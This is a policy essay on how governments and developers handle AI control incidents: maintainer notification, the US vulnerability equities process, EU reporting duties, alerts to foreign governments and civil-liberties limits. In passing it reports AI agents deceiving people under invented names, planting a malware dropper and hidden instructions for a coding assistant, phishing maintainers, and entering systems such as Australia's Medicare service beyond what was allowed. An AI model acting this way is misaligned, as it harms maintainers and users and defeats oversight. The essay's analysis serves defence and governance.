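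Notifying maintainers does not normally require a decision by public officials. Engineers can determine whether a flaw is real, who can repair it and how long the repair will take. Privately telling the person who can fix it also has little downside, so C in the earlier threshold formula is close to zero and even weak evidence justifies a message. Asking a minister first would add delay and reveal the flaw to one more office.

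### Who warned the maintainer in the AISI test

In the AISI test of July 2026, the first warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to work on. He found the agent's proposed change to myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and wrote on the project's public page that it contained "a hidden malware dropper" (code that installs malicious software), according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026). The agent disputed this under two invented names, and Demir began to doubt himself. He tested the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him check it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change.

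Demir must have posted before AISI shut the agent down on 28 July, since the agent replied to him. His warning was specific enough to act on, but it was public, so it also alerted the agent, which edited its code to look harmless. A private message would have avoided that, although the maintainer might have accepted the change before reading the message.

AISI learned on 28 July that the agent had targeted a real project. It worked with GitHub to notify the users involved before publishing its report on 4 August. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) lists the maintainer and Demir among the people AISI contacted. Neither AISI's public summary nor SC Media's article gives the date or wording of these notifications. AISI evidently told Demir that he had been arguing with an AI agent, which he had not suspected.

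The maintainer still needed to hear from AISI after rejecting the change. According to SC Media, the agent had also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads meant to capture their GitHub credentials. It had also hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in a second project, myPhotos. Demir found those instructions but could not have known about all the emails, whereas AISI had the agent's logs. Anyone who opened one of the downloads on 29 July could still have lost an account.

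A short message on the first day listing the agent's accounts, email addresses and links would have helped maintainers more than a full explanation a week later, without giving an attacker anything useful. AISI may have sent such a message, but the published reports do not show whether it did. Involving GitHub was sensible either way, because a maintainer who had just received emails from invented people had good reason to distrust an unexpected email from a British government laboratory.

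The usual 90-day timetable, which gives maintainers time to repair an existing flaw, did not apply here. The agent had tried to insert malicious code, and the maintainer had to stop the attack.

### When the government wants to keep a flaw

Disclosure becomes a government decision when an agency knows about a flaw that it might want to use. An intelligence service can get into an adversary's network through a flaw that nobody else knows about, and it may lose that access once the maintainer repairs the software. Until then, domestic hospitals and banks that run the same software remain exposed. Engineers can estimate the effects of losing the access and of leaving the software unrepaired, but they have no special authority to choose between them.

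In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for government use. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets the rules, which favour disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, a presidential review group had recommended something similar in 2013, partly because it thought the government was disclosing too little.

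An agency that learns of a flaw sends a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA runs. The case then goes to the Equities Review Board. Its members come from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The members consider four kinds of interest.

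| Interest | What the board considers |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what damage it could do, and whether users would install a fix |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations | What the flaw gives access to, and whether another method would work |
| Commerce | How a disclosure, or later news that the government had kept quiet, would affect its relations with industry |
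| Foreign relations | How other countries would react if they learned that the government knew |

The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes by majority. An agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should learn of the flaw within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the case every year. It can also compromise, for instance by telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

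The public sees very little of this. The policy requires an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, but the first public count came only in 2025, through Senator Ron Wyden. It gave 39 disclosures for 2023 but no figure for the flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot tell how often the stated preference for disclosure prevails. The NSA also runs the secretariat, even though it has an obvious interest in keeping flaws. But that interest does not always win within the agency. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

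### Flaws that a private model finds

The VEP applies when the government learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, regardless of who owns the model that found it. Under the policy, a flaw is publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so a developer that finds a flaw with its own model and tells the maintainer directly keeps the flaw out of the process. If NSA staff find a flaw while testing the same model before its release, the process should apply.

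The hard case arises when a developer tells the government about a flaw first. The flaw seems to qualify under the policy's wording, so the board could vote to keep it secret. That vote alone would not bind the developer, which could still tell the maintainer unless a contract or a secrecy law prevented it. The policy also recognises that nondisclosure agreements with private partners may limit what agencies can reveal. Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure terms when developers lend their models to the government for testing. These terms are meant to protect the developer's secrets, but a carelessly drafted clause might also stop the NSA from explaining a flaw to the maintainer who could fix it.

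Companies can now report software flaws to Gold Eagle, a voluntary government clearinghouse that checks reports and coordinates repairs. The same order told the Treasury to form it in consultation with the NSA and others, and the White House (2026) launched it in July. The order does not mention the VEP, so it leaves open whether the NSA may use a flaw that a company reports for repair. Officials could settle this by publishing a rule that every confirmed report goes promptly to the maintainer and that no agency may exploit the flaw in the meantime. Without such a rule, a cautious developer should tell the maintainer first.

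### Prompt notice or a short delay

AI has strengthened the case for prompt notice, because a flaw that one model can find is probably within reach of another. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. If that still held, reviewing each secret once a year might be tolerable. Suppose instead that rival models create a 1 percent chance each day that someone else finds a given flaw. The chance of rediscovery within d days is then

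1 − 0.99^d,

which is about 7 percent after a week, 60 percent after 90 days and 97 percent after a year. The 1 percent is invented, but at anything like that rate an annual review would come too late for most flaws. Healey and Daniel argue that the expected flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the VEP.

There are still legitimate reasons to delay telling maintainers about a flaw. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 policy, wanted the government to be able to use some flaws against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017). After an AI incident, the reasons will often be more modest. An agent may have taken over the maintainer's email account, in which case a warning sent there would reach the agent. Police may be watching an intruder who would notice if the flaw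 were suddenly fixed.

These operational reasons usually last for days, so the rule for AI incidents could be that whoever confirms a flaw tells the maintainer at once, unless an accountable official postpones the notice. The official could postpone it for up to 72 hours, giving written reasons, and a second official from outside the agency that wants the delay would have to approve any extension. Evidence that attackers are using the flaw should normally end the delay, since the maintainer's users are then already at risk. Joyce's argument would sometimes support keeping a flaw secret for months, but an intelligence agency that wants to do so should have to make its case to the full board.

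### The duty to report in the EU

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of hardware and software, requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products when they learn that attackers are exploiting them. The article took effect on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The manufacturer must notify a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also tell affected users. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and ENISA's online platform for these notices opened on the day the duty began.

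This duty does not replace notice to maintainers, because it starts only when the manufacturer knows about the exploitation and does not apply to an AI laboratory that finds a flaw in somebody else's product. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to report flaws in components, including open-source ones, to whoever maintains them. The Act's provisions on fines apply from the same date, so until then the reporting duty is binding but there is little means of enforcing it.

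An escape like the one through Artifactory might not meet the Act's definition of active exploitation. According to the law firm Freshfields, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used it without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents acted without permission, but nobody intended an attack, and lawyers could argue about whether software can be malicious. The Act has a separate category for severe incidents, which includes those that could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems, regardless of the attacker's motive. A manufacturer in JFrog's position would be wise to report under that category.

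The Act also lets a national team that receives a report delay sharing it with its counterparts in other countries if it has justified cybersecurity grounds. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. By the time the team receives the report, the manufacturer already knows about the flaw and can work on a repair, so this delay does much less harm than not telling the manufacturer.

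Volunteers who write software without any commercial activity are mostly outside the Act. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, will have to report later, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

Many maintainers are volunteers, and AI has greatly increased the number of vulnerability reports they receive. Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink* (2026) reports that vulnerability reports to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rose from two to ten a week. In February 2026 alone, Anthropic reported more than 500 serious flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software. Mythos was far better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. In one internal test, it produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox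 browser, while the best earlier model had produced two.

Early in the year, maintainers complained mostly about bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for reports in January after the share of genuine reports fell below one in 20. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes an agent that apparently published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, because he had rejected its submission. The agent apologised the next day.

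By August the reports had improved. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated" in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The improvement helps maintainers less than one might hope, because they have to repair a real flaw rather than just discard a false report.

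Suppose a team receives ten genuine reports a week and can fix five. Its backlog grows by five a week and reaches 65 after 13 weeks. A report that arrives then will wait another 13 weeks, so the standard 90-day deadline will expire before anyone starts on it. The finder must then either extend the deadline or publish a flaw that has no fix. Publishing has become much more dangerous. Security MEA cites an estimate that the average time between disclosure and confirmed exploitation has fallen from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day.

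The fivefold rise at Linux is the most reliable of these figures, but it comes from a single, unusually well-staffed project. None of the figures measures how many flaws maintainers can fix in a week, which would be the most useful thing to know. Small volunteer teams probably cope no better than the Linux developers.

Finders can take on some of the maintainer's work by merging duplicate reports, attaching a tested fix and agreeing on a pace the maintainer can manage. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published a five-stage plan based on its work with the programming language PHP. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have also each started coordination projects.

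Gold Eagle could help in the same way. Katie Moussouris, who had examined the Fable 5 jailbreak, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse would be valuable if it checked reports and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers. But its reports go through CERT/CC, which she said has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait there for weeks or months. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be an obvious target for hackers. Lorenc expects most finders to keep going to maintainers first, and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination.

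For ordinary flaws, officials need to decide how much to spend on fixes rather than how to keep the flaws secret. Collecting reports faster will not get the flaws fixed, but paying engineers to write and test patches for overloaded projects probably would.

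## Contacting foreign governments

JFrog could repair Artifactory for users everywhere without asking any government, but other incidents involve foreign governments directly. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Its engineers could tell Australia how and when the model got in and what it read, but only the US government could tell Australia what it would do in response.

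### Technical contact and official messages

In a technical exchange, staff at AISI, CISA or a similar body write to their counterparts abroad. They can share the network addresses an agent used, the times of the intrusion, digital fingerprints of malicious files, how many replays reproduced the behaviour, and what stopped it. They can do so without committing their government, and they can say that they are unsure of much of the information and correct it the next day.

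An official message comes from a minister, an ambassador or a head of government, and other countries will hold the state to it. The state can use it to promise to suspend a model, ask for help, assure them that an intrusion was not deliberate, or accept or assign blame. Xiyue leaves contact with foreign counterparts to officials, which makes sense for these messages but would be too slow for technical exchange. There, officials would do better to approve in advance what their experts may send and to whom.

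Naming a culprit is a political act even when the evidence is technical. Experts may be able to prove that an attack came from a certain company's servers, or that a certain model wrote the commands. Establishing whether a government ordered the attack usually requires intelligence about people, which the logs do not contain. Publicly accusing a government may commit the accuser to sanctions and invite retaliation. In May 2017 WannaCry, a self-spreading program, locked files in hospitals and companies around the world. A security researcher halted most of its spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran, but the White House did not publicly blame North Korea until December.

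Admitting fault can have legal consequences. A state is generally responsible for the actions of its own bodies, but not for those of a private company unless the state directed or controlled them. An engineer can report as a fact that an American company's model entered an Australian system. If a US official writes "we failed to prevent it", that implies the United States had a duty to prevent it, and Australia could cite the statement in a claim for compensation. Britain would find it harder to deny responsibility for the agent that argued with a student in Texas during the AISI test, because AISI is part of the British government. I would be surprised if that agent's conduct broke international law, but a lawyer should still read any apology before it is sent. A technical notice can avoid the problem by stating that it expresses no view on responsibility.

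### The channels in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but there is little public evidence that they are ready to do so. Their economic officials discussed early warnings at meetings in New York in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. After President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

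On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

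Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, does not mention the incident channel. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

An American official who needed to warn Beijing today would therefore probably have to use an embassy or an existing military line. China might not take the call. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

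The technical bodies have a network of their own, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founders in 2024 included Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Its members work together on benchmarks and tests. An AISI researcher can presumably call a colleague in Tokyo about a strange result, but the network has no formal role in crises, so no member is obliged to answer an emergency call at night.

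Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) when the President of Finland's office published it on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries a day later. The statement calls on governments to strengthen "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It names no contact point and sets no deadline, so signatories that learn of an incident have no new duty to tell anyone. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France or Japan at first.

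Those last three did sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The declaration calls rapid alert systems "essential", but its signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing reports of control incidents between governments, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They mention the institutes' network as a way to make evaluations more comparable, but give it no role in sending alerts. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the French group CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks teeth, which is hard to dispute on incident alerts.

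The most usable arrangement may be an older one, the cybersecurity directory that the United Nations opened in 2024. Each participating government can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Governments could use it now for an AI incident that involves hacking, and their technical staff could contact each other without waiting for the diplomats.

### Expert channels in earlier crises

Chatham House, a London policy institute, looked at earlier emergencies in a 2026 study on preparing for an AI crisis. It found that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom produce new ones. During the WannaCry cyberattack, experts in different countries could deal with one another outside the constraints of national politics and ordinary diplomacy. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments brought technical expertise into regulation. During COVID-19, many states centralised communication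 between scientists and decision-makers.

WannaCry is by far the best of these precedents for an AI incident, because the experts had to stop a program that was spreading across borders by the hour. The financial case is weaker because the study cites evidence that information technology made banks more resilient, which does not show that experts in different countries warned one another well. Centralised channels also had problems during COVID-19, when Britain's chief scientific adviser could not tell how his advice was reaching ministers.

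The institute wants governments to draft agreements before they need them. Its example is an American-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of potent greenhouse gases. The full draft was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For emergencies, the study recommends private back-channels between decision-makers, because large forums that work by consensus are too slow. It also proposes rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, most likely hosted by the institutes' network. Allies' existing intelligence-sharing agreements make such teams practical, but the teams would exclude China, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous.

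The study supports public attribution more strongly than an official should during an incident. It cites the joint British and EU attribution of a cyber threat to Russia in December 2024 as a powerful political signal, but also acknowledges that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 fed division and conspiracy theories. A government can usually immediately send the facts that help another country protect itself, and decide about blame later.

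### Health emergencies: the WHO procedure

The International Health Regulations give experts and an accountable official separate jobs. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be an international emergency. Its health officials assess whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, so a country cannot keep the WHO from looking into an outbreak by not reporting it.

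The director-general, whom member states elect, then convenes an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee advises on whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other states through international spread and may need a coordinated response. The director-general decides after considering the committee's advice, the evidence, the information from governments, and the risks to health and international traffic. The accompanying recommendations do not bind governments and lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

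In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had to use this power without a clear answer from his experts on mpox, then called monkeypox. The committee had advised against declaring an emergency in June, when there were about 3,000 reported cases in 47 countries. When it met again on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's backing.

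He told reporters how the committee had split and gave his reasons, including that the virus had spread rapidly to many countries that had not seen it before. The WHO also published the arguments on each side. Some opponents of the declaration thought the severity was low and the outbreak largely confined to men who have sex with men. Other opponents feared that declaring an emergency would increase stigma. Stigma would be an effect of the declaration and isn't evidence of how far the virus will spread, so the committee was weighing the decision as well as diagnosing the outbreak. Because the WHO published the reasons, outsiders could see which arguments concerned the outbreak and which concerned the effects of declaring an emergency.

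Cases peaked in August, and Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023. Vaccination and changes in behaviour probably account for much of the decline, though it is hard to say how much the declaration contributed to either. The case shows that an official can act on a disputed diagnosis without claiming that the experts agreed.

An AI version would need a body that governments trust to receive the reports, and no such body exists. It would also need both major AI powers to take part, but the United States announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO.

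### Nuclear accidents: the 1986 convention

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident needs far fewer institutions and procedures. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, when it made a brief announcement after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout earlier that day. States adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

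The duty to notify depends on three conditions:

- the accident involves a facility or activity of the state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control;
- it has released radioactive material or is likely to;
- the release has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for the safety of another state.

The government must then "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. This duty applies even if a private company runs the reactor. The message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. As further information becomes available, the government adds the assumed or established cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The government does not have to include an apology. Every party must also name a contact point, and the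 IAEA's must be available around the clock.

| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Event that may be an international emergency | Release that could affect another state's safety | "Serious" incident, with no public definition |
| Who sends the notice | Government where the event occurs | Government with jurisdiction over the facility | Either government |
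| Recipient | WHO | States at risk and the IAEA | The other government |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | None published |
| Role of outside experts | Committee advises the director-general | None required before notice | None published |

The nuclear wording would adapt well to control incidents. A government would have to notify another state when an agent run by a company in its jurisdiction had reached, or might reach, systems in that state in a way that could affect safety or security. This would cover the Medicare case if a non-public health system counts as a security matter, which it probably should. It would also cover near-misses, at least those likely to cross a border. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a 2025 meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, recommends mandatory reports of severe incidents and voluntary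 channels for near-misses. The same division would be a reasonable compromise for notices to other governments.

The convention's weaknesses would carry over too. The government that had the accident judges whether it could matter to other countries, and the treaty sets no penalty for judging wrongly. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary, and states would surely insist on a similar exception for military AI. Detecting the source of an AI incident is also harder. Sweden could measure Soviet fallout on its own soil, whereas Hugging Face detected an intrusion but could not tell whose model was behind it. The country that suffers an AI incident may learn of it before the developer's country does, so it would help to require the victim's government to ask other governments whether one of their developers was responsible.

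### When a warning could do harm

Staying silent is dangerous if an agent has already entered another country's networks. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead. Investigators in Beijing would have found American network addresses and an American model, and would have had little reason to suspect a badly run test. A message from Washington saying that the intrusion was unintended and listing the addresses to block could prevent retaliation.

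A warning can also show a rival how to attack. Advice to install a public fix reveals almost nothing, but before a fix exists, even the product's name shows skilled hackers where to look. Officials can sometimes send protective advice without describing the flaw, such as an instruction to disconnect package servers from the internet. They should be more cautious about sharing what a model can do than where an agent has been. For example, a foreign government needs to know that an agent is in its hospital network, but not how the developer elicited the attack.

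The source of the information may need protection as well. If the United States learned from an intercepted call that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an agent, a detailed warning to Beijing or to a third country might reveal the intercept. Intelligence agencies often write a short version of a report that omits the source so officials can share it more widely. A 2015 US directive requires intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but allows agencies to withhold a warning that would unduly endanger sources or methods. This duty would rarely apply to an agent that strays into a foreign database, because nobody's life is threatened, so an official would have to decide whether to warn at all.

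The recipient may also not believe the warning. On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow warned publicly that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and American officials said they had told the Russian authorities. President Putin dismissed such Western statements as resembling blackmail. On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. Beijing might be similarly suspicious of an American warning about AI, particularly if it came from Bessent. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Even allies may wonder about American motives after the Fable 5 order cut off their users.

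Officials could reasonably notify, by default, any state whose systems an agent has entered or is likely to enter, and choose the details case by case. If a dangerous ability has stayed inside a laboratory, I would not notify rivals by default, and I would let technical staff inform allies in general terms.

### Making a warning believable

Experts can help most by sending something the recipient can check without trusting the sender. The effect is easy to calculate with odds:

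new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not).

Details that a foreign government can check may persuade it far more than the sender's word. Suppose a Chinese analyst puts the chance that an American AI agent is loose in a hospital network at 5 percent, or odds of 5 to 95. The analyst thinks Washington is three times as likely to send a warning without details if the danger is real as if Washington is mistaken or lying, so receiving one raises the odds to 15 to 95, or about 14 percent. If the warning also lists a network address and a time, the analyst can search the hospital's logs for them. If a match is 40 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, finding one raises the odds to 600 to 95, or about 86 percent. An analyst who suspected that Washington had planted the traffic would use a smaller number than 40.

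The warning should include the confidence levels and replay counts that experts prepare for officials at home, and a second institute can repeat the work. The Chinese government might well believe a result from Singapore that it would doubt from the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even those. Such exchanges would let each side's experts learn how the other tests models before they have to judge an alarming result.

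Experts who must withhold details until the software is fixed can still prove later that they had them. They run the full report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and send the string with the warning. Changing one word of the report would change the string, and nobody can practically recover the report from the string. Once the software is fixed, they release the report and the recipient recomputes the string. A match proves that the sender had written the same report by the time of the warning, though the report could still be wrong.

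Recipients also need to know that a message is genuine, since an AI agent could invent a foreign official as easily as a maintainer's colleagues. Governments can exchange digital signature keys beforehand and practise using them. The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, used teletype because written messages gave both sides time to translate and think. Its operators sent test messages every hour. A channel for AI incidents could start with a weekly test message, which would at least establish who is responsible for answering.

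## Civil liberties, secrecy and review of the decision

A warning to a foreign government or a software maintainer may rest on records of what particular people typed into a model. An official who demands those records, shuts off the model or forbids anyone to discuss the flaw may infringe legal rights as well as cause other harm. Even in an emergency, American courts apply different tests to searches, restraints on speech, distinctions by nationality and penalties without a hearing, so an order can survive one challenge and fail another.

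### Users' logs

The logs of most control incidents in 2026 came from the developers' own tests and contained no customer conversations. When investigating a jailbreak, however, investigators want to know who else has used it, and that information is in customers' chats.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and normally requires the government to get a warrant. It does not restrict a developer that reads its own logs to find a fault. But if the FBI directs the developer to search certain customers' chats, a court may treat the developer as the government's agent. CAISSI staff could create the same problem if they sat with the developer's engineers and suggested whose accounts to open.

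The Supreme Court held in 1979 that callers had no constitutional protection for the numbers they dialled, because they had given those numbers to the telephone company. A federal appeals court protected the contents of email in 2010, and in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to extend its 1979 reasoning to records of a phone's movements. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and marriages, so a chat is much more like an email than a dialled number, and a cautious official would get a warrant before obtaining one.

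The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from volunteering the contents to the government. A company may disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it to act without delay. It may hand over only communications that relate to the emergency, and this exception does not require it to hand over anything.

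A chat in which someone is using a model to disable a hospital's ventilators would qualify. The theft of Hugging Face's code, however serious, probably would not. A company may also disclose what is needed to protect its own rights or property, but that exception does not clearly cover an attack on somebody else. The Act may not cover chatbots at all, because Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or process data for customers. Some of the Act's protection for stored data does not apply if the company may use the contents for other purposes, and many developers reserve a right to train on chats.

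Officials can often avoid these uncertainties. The Act lets the government require a company to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while officials seek a warrant, which a judge can approve by telephone. No official has to read the records in the meantime. Investigators who want to reproduce a jailbreak need the prompts more than the names, so the developer can remove account details before sharing the prompts. They need identities only to find out who was responsible, as with the suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

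### Blocking a model, code or a publication

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, as he would to ship a weapon. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules for encryption source code were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get prompt review in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer.

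*Bernstein* is not binding because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government has more room to regulate what code does. The procedural part of *Bernstein* has stronger support because it relies on a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that decision, the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof, any restraint before a ruling must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

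An order that stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights would resemble Bernstein's case. An order suspending a model that customers use over the internet would resemble it less. The government would argue that it was stopping a machine from writing attacks, regardless of its users' opinions. Courts usually uphold such a measure if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. A complete shutdown would stop journalists and students as well as attackers from using the model, so the official would need to explain why blocking certain requests was not enough. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's replies were speech.

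The government would find it much harder to defend an order that forbade a researcher to describe a jailbreak, or a company to say why its model was shut down. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. The government would have a better case for suppressing working exploit code for unpatched hospital software than for suppressing a general account of an incident.

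### Treating people differently by nationality

The Fable 5 order barred foreign nationals, but not Americans, from using the model. If a state treated its residents differently based on citizenship, courts would normally demand a compelling reason. They demand far less of the federal government, which controls immigration and foreign affairs. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries after asking little more than whether the restrictions had a plausible link to national security. People outside the United States can seldom invoke the Constitution.

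A challenge on this ground would therefore probably fail, but nationality is still not a good test of danger. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a Canadian nurse and would be far more likely to want to. A ban on foreigners would also do little to stop a Chinese intelligence officer with a stolen American account.

Employers that apply export controls too broadly also risk breaking anti-discrimination law. US immigration law protects permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum from most discrimination over citizenship status, and export rules do not treat them as foreign. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-control checks had imposed unnecessary burdens on non-citizens. An urgent order should state exactly which staff it covers.

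### The evidence a company may see

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small wind-farm companies in Oregon. Some of the sites were in or near restricted airspace used by the Navy. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. Ralls had made its case to the committee without being told what evidence it had to answer.

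In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated due process by taking Ralls's property without first giving the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence. The court did not give Ralls its wind farms back or require officials to reveal classified material. It also did not review the president's judgment of the danger, because the statute barred courts from doing so.

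The D.C. Circuit applied the same rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies without first showing it the evidence. The government argued that advance notice might let companies hide their foreign ties. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) replied that the government needed a "particularized" reason to postpone notice, and that Hesai had already been on the list. He also refused to assume that Hesai's reply would have made no difference.

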